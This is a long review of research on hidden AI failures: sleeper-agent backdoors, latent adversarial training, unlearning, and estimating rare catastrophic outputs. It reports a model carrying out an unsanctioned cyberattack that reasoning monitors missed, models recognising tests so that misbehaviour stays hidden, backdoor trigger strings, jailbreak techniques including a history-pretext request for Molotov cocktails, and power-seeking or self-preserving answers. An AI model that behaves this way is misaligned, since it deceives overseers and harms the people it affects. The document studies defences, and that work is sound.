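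Some evidence suggests that the newer models really are better. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue its task. The reduction appeared on a test that the company had kept separate from training, which suggests a real change in one part of the problem but doesn't show how much of the fall in attacks came from training. Anthropic also acknowledged that its audits before release had not revealed how severe the misbehavior could be. The audits had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated.

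### An observation that would separate removal from concealment

To distinguish removal from hiding, researchers must observe the model when it has the same opportunity to misbehave but no sign that anyone is testing it. The rate of misbehavior will stay low if training has removed the failure, but will return toward its earlier level if training has only taught the model to recognize tests. In the formula above, this means measuring $c_{\text{use}}$ directly, before and after training.

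Hubinger's team could do this because they had the real tag, and the 100% rate after adversarial training showed that the behavior remained. OpenAI's edits are the closest equivalent for a natural failure. Suppose removing all mention of testing raised a trained model's rate from 0.4% to 1%, and the untrained model's rate from 13% to 15%. Training would then have removed most of the behavior. If the trained model's rate instead rose to 12%, training would mostly have hidden it.

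Such edits affect only the awareness a model writes down. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 afterward what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers said it was an alignment test, although the model had mentioned this in only 2% of runs. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but a model's silence is weak evidence that it suspects nothing. More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. In another set of tests, the AI Security Institute found that every model it examined could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from records of real use when asked to.

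Developers can also look for the failure in records of real use, where there is no test for the model to recognize. They would have to judge what a model did separately from the reasons it gave. Anthropic ran monitors that read models' reasoning over transcripts of its own incidents, and they missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led them to classify its targets as simulated. Records of real use also reveal a failure only after it has happened, which is too late for the worst failures.

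A model's internal activations might reveal a hidden failure before it happens. Anthropic researchers recorded the activations of the *Sleeper Agents* models for the answers "yes" and "no" to a question about whether they were deceptive. The difference between the two was a good indicator of when a model was about to misbehave. Hubinger cautioned that this might not work on deception that arises naturally, because the way the team planted the behavior could have affected how the models represented it.

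## 2022–2026: Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training made Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* models better at recognizing their trigger, because the training prompts never contained it. But a model that reacts to a trigger has to represent it somewhere in its activations, so an adversary that can change those activations might set off the bad behavior without the trigger. In June 2022, Adam Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* proposed training models against such an adversary. Christiano had suggested in 2018 that an adversary could control part of a model's computation. Jermyn presented his method as a form of relaxed adversarial training, with changes to activations replacing descriptions of inputs.

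### The Surgeon and the Agent

Jermyn called the model in training the Agent and its adversary the Surgeon. Each training step has three parts:

1. The Agent processes an input, producing activations and an output.
2. The Surgeon, which has access to all of this, searches for a change to the activations that gives the Agent a high loss.
3. The training program updates the Agent's parameters to lower that loss, treating the Surgeon's change as fixed.

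In the earlier example, a model misbehaves when it reads the factors of RSA-2048. Suppose one neuron in a middle layer stays at 0 until the model detects the factors, then jumps to 10, and later layers trigger catastrophic behavior whenever this neuron is above 5. A red team that can only write prompts would have to factor the number, but the Surgeon only has to raise the neuron to 6. The Agent then misbehaves during training, and the update weakens the link between the neuron and the behavior. If the link disappears, the factors no longer trigger the behavior, even though nobody has found them.

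Jermyn compared the Surgeon's changes to intrusive thoughts. The Surgeon can make the Agent "think" of hurting people while it reads a harmless input, and the Agent should learn not to act on such thoughts.

He wanted the Surgeon to be simple, because a capable model with goals of its own might train the Agent to share those goals and deceive people. A simple Surgeon could follow the gradient of the loss, or try random changes and keep the most damaging ones, much as software testers feed a program odd values to make it crash.

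### Limits on the Surgeon

As Christiano had recognized, an adversary of this kind needs limits. If the aim is a language model that never writes the word "kill", for example, an unrestricted Surgeon can push the activations in the last layer toward that word. Jermyn therefore wanted to keep the Surgeon out of the last few layers, let it change no more than about 10% of the activations in any other layer, and cap the size of each change. Developers would need interpretability tools to check the layers the Surgeon couldn't touch.

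He expected researchers to find suitable limits by experimenting on small models. A Surgeon with too much power is easy to notice, because the Agent never stops failing. Developers could also begin with strict limits and relax them as the Agent improves.

A reader pointed out a problem with capping each change. If the cap in the RSA example is 2, the Surgeon can't lift the neuron from 0 to above 5. It could make small changes to the many neurons that feed into this one, but finding the right combination might be as hard as factoring the number. The reader suggested a total budget that the Surgeon could spend on a few large changes or many small ones. Jermyn liked the suggestion, and later experimenters used a limit of this kind:

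$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}\;\le\;\epsilon$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the change to activation $j$. With a budget of $\epsilon=6$, an adversary can change one activation by 6 or 3,600 activations by 0.1 each. This is enough to flip the switch in the example, but not a switch that needs a value of 20. Nobody knows in advance how large a budget a hidden switch requires, and a larger budget makes it easier to break the model in ways that no input could.

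### Scrambled internals and established deception

Training rewards the Agent for withstanding the Surgeon. The Agent can do this by no longer acting on bad thoughts, or by processing information in a form that the Surgeon can't exploit. When a reader raised this problem, Jermyn agreed that training would favor internals that are harder to attack, but hoped that it would more easily produce real robustness. The reader replied that the model would need only an encryption scheme slightly beyond the Surgeon's abilities. A stronger Surgeon would require a stronger scheme, but a Surgeon simple enough for people to trust may not be strong enough.

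Jermyn thought the method would fail on a model that had already become robustly deceptive, since its internals might be too obscure for the Surgeon to attack, so developers would have to use the method from the start. He suspected that early deception would consist of a small circuit that detects training and controls a switch, and that the Surgeon could find the switch before the model learned to conceal it. Another reader pointed out that this assumes deception develops gradually. Jermyn agreed, and thought the assumption safer for a model trained from scratch than for one assembled from pretrained parts. The main experiments that followed applied the method to models that had already finished their main training, so they did not test using it from the start.

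### The two objectives

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested the idea on image classifiers and language models. They divided a network into its early layers $f_\theta$, which turn an input into activations, and its later layers $g_\theta$, which turn the activations into an output. Ordinary adversarial training then looks for

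$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

while latent adversarial training (LAT) looks for

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The only difference is where the adversary adds its change $\delta_i$. In both cases, projected gradient descent finds the change, so the Surgeon is just a search procedure, as Jermyn wanted.

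Moving $\delta_i$ past the early layers lets the adversary create activations that no input would produce, which makes LAT a relaxed form of adversarial training. Casper and colleagues used these edits as stand-ins for inputs that developers hadn't foreseen, not to protect models from people who edit activations. They kept every altered activation within the range that occurred naturally in the same batch of examples. Other researchers had used LAT on image classifiers since at least 2018, mainly to resist familiar attacks on pixels.

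### Images, injuries and generated text

For each experiment, Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors in a model, then trained it further on clean data with ordinary adversarial training, LAT or random changes to its activations. They measured its performance on ordinary data and on the backdoor triggers, and tested the classifiers against attacks not used in training. For ordinary adversarial training of the language models, they changed the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, because a gradient search can't directly alter text.

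Since improving robustness often reduces accuracy, they examined the trade-offs each method could achieve. They plotted many versions of each model and drew a frontier through those that no other version beat on both robustness and accuracy. The figures below compare how much each method increased the area under this frontier, not how much it changed accuracy.

For images, LAT's improvement was 68% greater than that of ordinary adversarial training, both on 18 unfamiliar attacks and on backdoors triggered by a patch pasted into the picture. It was only 1.5% greater on backdoors triggered by a natural feature that some pictures already contained. This smallest gain is probably the most relevant, because rare natural triggers are closer to what worries alignment researchers. Ordinary adversarial training often made the classifier more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks.

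The second experiment used Redwood's injury data. LAT's improvement was 1.1% greater on the attacks Redwood's contractors had written and 1.0% greater on the planted backdoors. LAT did best where a classifier balanced ordinary and robust performance about equally, and did not always outperform the alternatives elsewhere.

For text generation, they first trained Llama-2-7B-chat on a mixture of good and bad responses, then on good ones alone, to see whether it would forget the bad ones. Of the two datasets they used, LAT did better at making the model forget harmful text from one and no better on the other. LAT also removed the same eight backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training on one dataset but worse on the other, which was the only experiment where LAT clearly did worse.

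In some of the text-generation runs, further training entrenched the backdoors, making the model more likely to give the planted response. This happened with all three methods, including the one that used random changes, and depended on the settings and on when training stopped. Casper and colleagues could see it only because they had the triggers. They also found LAT less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and sensitive to the choice of layer, which they picked by trying several. A developer who doesn't know the hidden failure would find it much harder to tell a good setting from a harmful one.

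### Steering toward a chosen failure

An untargeted adversary succeeds whenever the model departs from the right answer. If the right answer is a refusal, gibberish counts as a success, and training may prepare the model for a failure that doesn't matter. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, therefore had the adversary steer the model toward a particular bad output $\tilde y_i$:

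$$\delta_i^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,\tilde y_i\big)$$

The model then learns to give the good output $y_i$ despite this change:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i^*),\,y_i\big)$$

For jailbreaks, each training example consists of a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. With the adversary's change in place, the loss is

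$$-\log P(\text{refusal})-\log\big(1-P(\text{harmful answer})\big)$$

If the adversary raises the probability of the harmful answer to 90%, the second term is 2.3. Once training lowers that probability to 1%, the term falls to 0.01. A model could also keep this loss low by refusing everything, so the researchers added training on harmless requests without an adversary. They found that changing four layers spread evenly through the network usually worked better than changing one.

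### Results on jailbreaks

All the models in these experiments date from 2023 or 2024 and have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against three versions of Llama-3-8B, along with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
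| Rewording by another language model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt, a gradient-guided search for text to add | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG, another such search | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |
| MMLU score | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The version with LAT resisted every attack at least as well as the others, but its MMLU score fell by 2.5 percentage points. It also received adversarial training on its embeddings, so the table doesn't show how much LAT contributed on its own. On Llama-2, Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the embedding method without LAT and found that adding LAT gave the best average robustness. Training with an untargeted adversary worked about as well against some attacks, but much worse against prefilling and GCG.

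Latent adversarial training (LAT) took much less computation than R2D2, the strongest baseline, which trains a model on adversarial text and has to search for that text repeatedly. On Llama-2, the version with LAT matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network and about 36 times fewer GPU hours. LAT adjusts activations directly by gradient, which takes far fewer steps than finding words with the same effect.

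These success rates cover only known attacks. The researchers jailbroke the Llama-3 model by hand with a simple pretext. The user claimed to be studying history, asked about the origins of Molotov cocktails and then asked how to make one.

### Removing backdoors without the trigger

For the backdoor experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues used five language models that Rando and colleagues had trained to give harmful responses whenever a secret keyword appeared. They tried to remove the behavior with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another, and then with DPO and LAT together. During LAT, the model learned to prefer harmless responses even as the adversary steered it toward harmful ones.

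They ran each method with ordinary prompts, and again with a red team's guesses at the trigger. A separate model then scored responses to prompts containing the real trigger, giving safer responses higher scores.

| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO with LAT and guessed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
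| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

In the fifth model, whose trigger was "CalatheaOrnata", DPO alone strengthened the backdoor, resulting in a score of −12.7, while LAT with guessed triggers raised the score to 2.4. MMLU scores fell by less than one percentage point when LAT used ordinary prompts.

LAT worked far better than DPO alone, but the triggers may still have had some effect. Without a trigger, the models trained with LAT scored between 3.1 and 4.3. With the trigger, the four in the table scored one to four points lower. Guessed triggers reduced the gap to less than a point in every model except the one with the apple juice trigger, where it stayed above three points.

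### The claim to have solved the sleeper-agent problem

Sheshadri and colleagues wrote that their results suggest LAT is "a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem". Whether this is right depends on what a developer knows about the backdoor. Their method had no access to the trigger, and its examples of bad behavior came from a separate collection of harmful text rather than from the backdoored models. But the examples were still of the same kind as the hidden behavior, which was giving harmful answers, and the adversary searched for activations that led to such answers.

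An adversary that steers a model toward harmful advice might never find the activations that produce the flawed code in *Sleeper Agents*. LAT might work well if the developer suspected flawed code and supplied examples of it, but a developer who had not thought of it would have no target to give the adversary. Untargeted LAT doesn't need a target, but it sometimes entrenched backdoors in Llama-2.

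The experiment is therefore good evidence that LAT can remove a known kind of behavior with an unknown trigger. This is progress, since ordinary adversarial training needs the trigger or something close to it. The experiment doesn't show that LAT can remove a bad behavior that nobody anticipated. The backdoored models were also small and were not Anthropic's, and the behavior in *Sleeper Agents* was hardest to remove from large models.

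### Unlearning

Developers sometimes want to remove knowledge as well as behaviors from a model. Sheshadri and colleagues first tried to make Llama-2-7B forget Harry Potter. An existing method, Who's Harry Potter (WHP), trains the model on copies of the books with generic names and details. The researchers made a contrastive version of WHP that also penalizes the model for predicting the original text, and then added an adversary that steered the model toward that text. They used GPT-4 to rate how much familiarity with the books the model's answers showed.

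| Test of familiarity | Original model | WHP | Contrastive WHP | Contrastive WHP with LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in Spanish | 0.683 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.012 |
| Jailbreak prompts | 0.463 | 0.059 | 0.066 | 0.034 |
| Prompts with a summary of the books | 0.575 | 0.071 | 0.116 | 0.039 |
| Prompts with passages from the books | 0.705 | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
| MMLU score | 46.7% | 46.3% | 45.6% | 43.9% |

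LAT gave the lowest familiarity on every test, but WHP had already removed most of that familiarity, and LAT lowered the MMLU score more than the other methods did. In a variant, the researchers scaled the adversary's budget to how much activations naturally vary in each direction. This weakened the unlearning but did less damage to general ability.

They then tried to remove potentially dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity from Zephyr-7B, another open model, using two methods with and without LAT. Gradient ascent penalizes the model for predicting text on these subjects, while representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's activations for such text toward a random direction. Gradient ascent lowered the model's score on multiple-choice biology questions from 62.5% to 37.4%, and adding LAT lowered it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. On cybersecurity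 questions, the model scored 28.4% after RMU alone and 24.4% after RMU with LAT.

To test whether the knowledge was really gone, the researchers retrained each model up to 20 times on the same two examples of the forbidden text and recorded its best score.

| Method | Biology after retraining | Cybersecurity after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 63.0% | 42.2% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 55.4% | 40.0% |
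| RMU | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| RMU with LAT | 43.0% | 31.0% |

The original model scored 62.5% and 43.2%, so two examples were enough to undo almost all of the effect of gradient ascent. On average, retraining recovered 74.7% of the lost performance in models without LAT and 59.9% in models with it. Two short texts can't teach a model a whole field, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model. Sheshadri and colleagues hoped that LAT removes the circuits responsible for a behavior, and said their results support this but do not confirm it. The retraining test suggests that, at least for knowledge, LAT mostly makes the circuits harder to reach.

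### Comparisons by other groups

Later tests gave mixed results. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight ways of removing dangerous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B. Their score takes the fall in accuracy on biology questions, subtracts the fall in general ability, and divides by the largest possible fall in biology, so that 1 is ideal. RMU lowered biology accuracy from 70% to 26% and general ability by 6 points. Its score was therefore

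$$\frac{(0.70-0.26)-0.06}{0.70-0.25}=0.84$$

With LAT, general ability fell slightly less, by 5 points, but biology accuracy fell only to 32%, for a score of 0.73. Sheshadri and colleagues had found the reverse on Zephyr. Three researchers worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely explanation. LAT's sensitivity to its settings is more plausible.

In the same study, models that were easier to break by changing their activations were also easier to break with prompts, which supports one of LAT's premises. Che and colleagues compared testing models with activation changes to designing a building for several times its expected load. However, the correlation covers only prompts that existing attacks can find, so it provides little evidence about triggers that no attacker can produce.

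*MixAT* (2025) used a stricter measure than average attack success, counting a failure for each of 40 harmful requests if any of several attacks worked. The researchers tested the model released by Sheshadri's team and trained another with the same public code. The last column gives the share of harmless requests that each model answered, on a test designed to catch models that refuse too much.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Requests on which at least one attack worked | Harmless requests answered |
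|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 90% | 98.0% |
| LAT, released model | 40% | 63.6% |
| LAT, retrained | 67.5% | 84.4% |
| MixAT | 25% | 40.0% |

MixAT reports a failed attempt to reproduce the released model's robustness. On Zephyr-7B, one version of LAT barely helped, and another reduced the model's MMLU score to 22.9%, no better than guessing. On Qwen2.5-14B, LAT lowered the figure in the middle column from 100% to 75%.

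The table also shows that the released model refused more than a third of requests that only sound dangerous, a problem earlier tests had missed. Sheshadri and colleagues reported that their Llama-3 model answered 99.8% of harmless requests, but they had used a different set. Across the four versions, the more robust models always refused more requests, so some of the apparent progress may be general caution.

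MixAT first rewords a harmful request in a way that might persuade the model, then changes the embeddings of the reworded text. The adversary therefore starts near an attack that a person could type. The researchers argue that methods that change only activations or embeddings leave gaps because most of the changes don't correspond to any text. The researchers estimated that training Llama-3-8B cost about $7 with LAT and $8 with MixAT.

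### Tests at the AI Security Institute and EleutherAI

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues brought LAT closer to practical use. They worked at the UK's AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a group that trains and releases open models, and studied which safeguards survive when users can retrain a model. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and used LAT to strengthen circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes harmful text.

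Circuit breaking performed about as well without LAT as with it, although LAT tended to help more against some prompt-based attacks. Filtering biology texts out of the original training data worked much better against retraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on dangerous material, more than ten times as many as models with the other safeguards. They could still use dangerous information that appeared in a prompt, but circuit breaking helped prevent that. Combining retraining with such prompts defeated every safeguard tested. O'Brien and colleagues released models with different combinations of filtering and later safeguards for other researchers to study.

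The advantage of filtering is consistent with the retraining results from 2024, since an attacker cannot revive something the model never learned. But developers can filter out only topics they can identify, and no list of topics covers a model's own unintended goals.

### Did training scramble the internals?

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova et al., 2025) provides some evidence on the worry that LAT would push models to obscure their internals. The paper compares how three versions of Llama-2-7B represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The two most important directions in activation space accounted for about 54% of the variation in this difference in the original model, 49% after adversarial training on embeddings, and 74% after LAT.

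Abbas and colleagues expected LAT to spread the information out, but it concentrated it instead. The more concentrated signal was also easier to exploit for someone who could edit the model's activations. This result counts against the idea that LAT always makes a model harder to read. It doesn't address the case Jermyn feared, because refusal is behavior that developers want, and nobody had given the model a goal that it could protect by hiding.

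### Which activations should the adversary reach?

*Enhancing safety alignment in LLMs via realistic latent adversarial training*, a project description from the University of Oxford, argues that the usual budget is a poor limit on the adversary because it allows some activations that no real prompt could produce. Training the model to resist these impossible attacks reduces its general ability. To limit this loss, researchers keep the adversary close to known harmful requests, which may exclude attacks that nobody has thought of. The project proposes to let the adversary search more widely, but only among activations that some prompt could produce.

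This might make LAT more efficient against jailbreaks, but it would be difficult to apply to Jermyn's original case. Some prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048, so the activations it would cause are reachable, but nobody can write the prompt to confirm this. A method that searched for prompts to decide which activations were reachable would therefore exclude the states LAT was meant to cover. Hubinger's 2019 scheme had a similar difficulty, because requiring proof that a trigger could occur would have ruled out some real triggers.

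*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) examines why training on altered embeddings that match no text should protect a model against adversarial text. For a simplified kind of transformer, it derives a bound on the harm that adversarial prompts can do, and the bound falls as the changes to embeddings during training get larger. This is a reason to expect some protection against real prompts, though the mathematics covers only the simplified model.

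### Variants in 2026

By 2026, other researchers were using LAT as an established tool. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) includes it in a study of jailbreak defenses, and *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses it to stop three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from leaking private information. The first allowed the adversary a budget of 6 and the second a budget of 2. These numbers don't show which test was harder, because typical activation size differs between models and layers. In 2024, Casper and colleagues had already found the budget hard to interpret.

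*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tries to reduce the computation further. It searches for attacks on a smaller stand-in for the model, which keeps only the neurons that seem most important, and trains a small number of added parameters instead of the whole network. This approach depends on the stand-in having the same weaknesses as the full model. The stand-in could omit neurons that rarely activate but change the model's behavior when they do.

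The LAT variant most relevant to unforeseen failures gives the adversary a different goal. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) applies LAT to 66 statements about personality traits and uses no examples of harmful requests. Earlier LAT work had used 500 to 4,500 harmful examples and at least 150,000 harmless ones. The method treats a model as a mixture of characters and assumes that attacks work by bringing out an undesirable one. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes the training process, which uses statements from a public collection of personality questions. The adversary changes the model's activations to make it agree with an undesirable statement, and the model learns to keep disagreeing.

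Because the training data mention no harms, every harmful request in a later test is a new kind of case for the model. This is closer than targeted LAT to the situation of a developer who can't list the possible failures. The method still requires the hidden behavior to depend on the same traits as the statements. A backdoor that inserts a flaw into otherwise normal code might involve no change of character, and an adversary working with these statements would then find it only by chance.

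## 2024–2026: Estimating failures that testing cannot find

Latent adversarial training still depends on a search, because the adversary has to find activations that make the model misbehave. In September 2024, the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposed that developers instead analyze a model's structure to estimate the probability that it acts catastrophically, even if they can't find a single input on which it does.

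### The quantity and the catastrophe detector

The post's example is an AI engineering assistant $M$ that reads a project description $x$ and suggests an action $M(x)$. A catastrophe detector $C$ outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. For project descriptions drawn from a distribution $D$, the quantity to estimate is

$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))=1\big]$$

Strict worst-case reliability would require this probability to be zero for a distribution that includes every input the model could receive. In practice, a developer would want it low enough that a catastrophe is unlikely for as long as the model is in use.

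The Alignment Research Center assumed that the detector has a reasonable chance of catching any catastrophe, and that an assistant can be useful while almost never triggering it. It also assumed that developers can use the detector in training, but that it would be impractical to check every output afterward. The detector might be a weaker, trusted AI that has more time than the assistant, can question the assistant and run experiments, and flags anything it doesn't understand.

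Such a detector can miss most catastrophes and still be useful. If it catches one in a thousand, the estimate will be a thousand times too low, but a dangerous model may still score far higher than a harmless one. The method fails if the detector has no chance of recognizing some catastrophe and the assistant knows this. It also fails if harmless actions trigger the detector more often than a deceptive model gives itself away. The center did not know how to build a good enough detector, but it worked on estimation first because it thought estimation was more likely to prove impossible.

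### Why a failed search is weak evidence

The center argues against relying on adversarial training partly for the familiar reasons that a red team may miss some inputs and a model may recognize a test. It adds that even a very careful deceptive model will probably mistake a test for real use occasionally. If it does so once in a trillion inputs, a red team will almost certainly never see it happen. But a harmless model is far less likely to take a catastrophic action by accident, because such actions are complicated. If its chance of doing so is one in $10^{30}$, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of a million in either direction would still distinguish the two models.

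### Multiplying five rates

Suppose a model fails only when five particular neurons are active at once, and each is active on one input in a hundred. If they are independent, the failure rate is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^5=10^{-10}$$

or one in ten billion. A tester who runs a million random inputs has a 0.01% chance of seeing a failure. However, each neuron will be active on about 10,000 of those inputs, enough to measure its rate to within about 1%. Multiplying the five measured rates gives the failure rate to within about 2%.

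Multiplying the rates is valid only if the neurons are independent. Suppose one input in ten million contains something that activates all five. The true failure rate is then about one in ten million, a thousand times the estimate, and the tester would have little chance of noticing. A million inputs have only a 10% chance of including such an input, and the measured rates of single neurons would hardly change. Checking pairs of neurons wouldn't help either, because each pair should be active together on about 100 of the million inputs by chance, and the common cause adds an average of only 0.1.

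A network's own structure can create this kind of dependence. In one of the center's examples, a network's first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input. The second layer computes the same function and outputs 1 if the two answers agree, so the output is always 1. But a method that models one layer at a time, and can't analyze the function, treats the answers as two independent coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance that the output is 1. A correct estimate has to account for both layers doing the same calculation, so the center concluded that the method would eventually have to model all the layers together.

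### Rare outputs of small language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four methods for estimating the probability that a language model would choose a particular token that it rarely chooses as the next one. The models had one, two or four layers. The inputs were random sequences of eight kinds, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code, with each token drawn independently.

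The researchers first ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to learn the true token probabilities, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could then use only about 65,000 runs, so random sampling would almost always have estimated zero.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, the technique DeepMind's researchers used when they tested dangerous situations more often and then corrected for the oversampling. One chooses each input token separately, favoring tokens that tend to raise the target's score. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score together.

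The other two use activation extrapolation, which fits a probability distribution to the model's activations or output scores and estimates how often they would produce the rare output. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The more elaborate one works as follows:

1. Run the model on $n$ random inputs and record its final activations.
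2. Split each set of activations into two parts, one along a direction that matters for the target token and one containing everything else.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives $n^2$ artificial sets of activations.
4. Count the share that would produce the target token.

With 65,000 runs, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations. If the two parts are independent and contribute equally to the output, about 10,000 runs are enough for an event with a probability of one in 100 million.

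The table gives the typical factor by which each method's estimates missed the true probability, calculated from the paper's average squared errors on a logarithmic scale.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best constant guess, equivalent to random sampling | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Extrapolation from a bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Extrapolation from recombined activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
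| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling did best on average, and the random walk had the advantage in the largest model. The ranking varied with the inputs. On Spanish words, for example, recombining activations beat the random walk at every model size. These figures overstate how well all the methods would work in practice, because Wu and Hilton corrected each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer estimating the probability of a failure too rare to sample would have no true probabilities with which to make that correction.

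The errors from recombining activations fell with many more runs but leveled off above those of importance sampling. More data would have removed any error caused by an unequal split between the two parts, so the remaining error came from treating the parts as independent when they were not.

The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives two reasons why the center still preferred extrapolation. First, importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output, which nobody can do if that output is, for example, a chosen 256-bit hash. Yet treating hashes as random makes it easy to estimate that hash's probability at about one in $10^{77}$. Second, training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, since it uses the failures that the search found, while training to lower an extrapolated estimate could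 work without any examples of failure.

The experiment was far simpler than the problem that motivated it. A filter can easily block a single token, but a catastrophic plan would take many tokens and perhaps many actions. The tokens in real prompts also aren't independent.

### From a small test to a large deployment

A test may contain a few hundred prompts, while a deployed model answers billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, extrapolates from the test prompts by measuring how close each one came to causing a failure.

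A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that it usually refuses may still have some chance of getting a harmful answer. The researchers called this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, $p$. Even when $p$ is small for each prompt, the chance of at least one harmful answer grows with the number of prompts.

Their method concentrates on the most dangerous prompts. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly the highest value to expect among $n$ prompts. They found that for large $n$ it often follows the pattern

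$$-\ln Q(n)=c\,n^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are constants. They estimated both by fitting a line to the ten highest values in the test, after a logarithmic transformation.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities above 0.0045% and the top 0.1% above 0.67%. The values of $-\ln Q$ are 10 and 5, so $-\ln Q$ halves each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Extending this pattern gives forecasts of 2.5 for 10,000 prompts and 1.25 for 100,000, so the most dangerous prompt would produce a harmful answer about 8% of the time in the smaller deployment and 29% in the larger. A developer could expect a fairly reliable jailbreak in the larger deployment even if no prompt in the test had produced a harmful answer on its first try.

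Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, deployment sizes and models, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low, and therefore falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

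Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single run to compute. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

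This is good evidence about failures that become gradually more likely from one prompt to the next, but it is little help with sudden changes. If a model misbehaves only when it reads the factors of RSA-2048, the ten most dangerous test prompts may all have elicitation probabilities near zero, and the fitted line won't predict the jump. The largest deployments in the study were at most a thousand times the size of the test, and their prompts came from the same source as the test prompts, whereas real attackers change their prompts when they fail.

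In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues also studied the randomness in a model's answers and argued that most safety evaluations neglect it.

### Competing with random sampling

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center adopted a more concrete goal. Its *Competing with sampling* conjectures that for any network, some explanation of the network's structure would let a "mechanistic" method estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. The explanation could be as large as the network, and people would not need to understand it, because a program would use it.

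Mechanistic methods never rely on the assumption that a network behaves the same on unexamined inputs as on examined ones. Suppose a network takes 100-bit inputs, its structure gives no reason to expect any output but 0, and it outputs 1 on the first hundred inputs tried. Random sampling would estimate an average output of 1, while a mechanistic method would estimate $100/2^{100}$, which is almost zero, unless it had an explanation of why the other outputs should also be 1. This caution is appropriate for a model that may behave well only on the inputs its developers test, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

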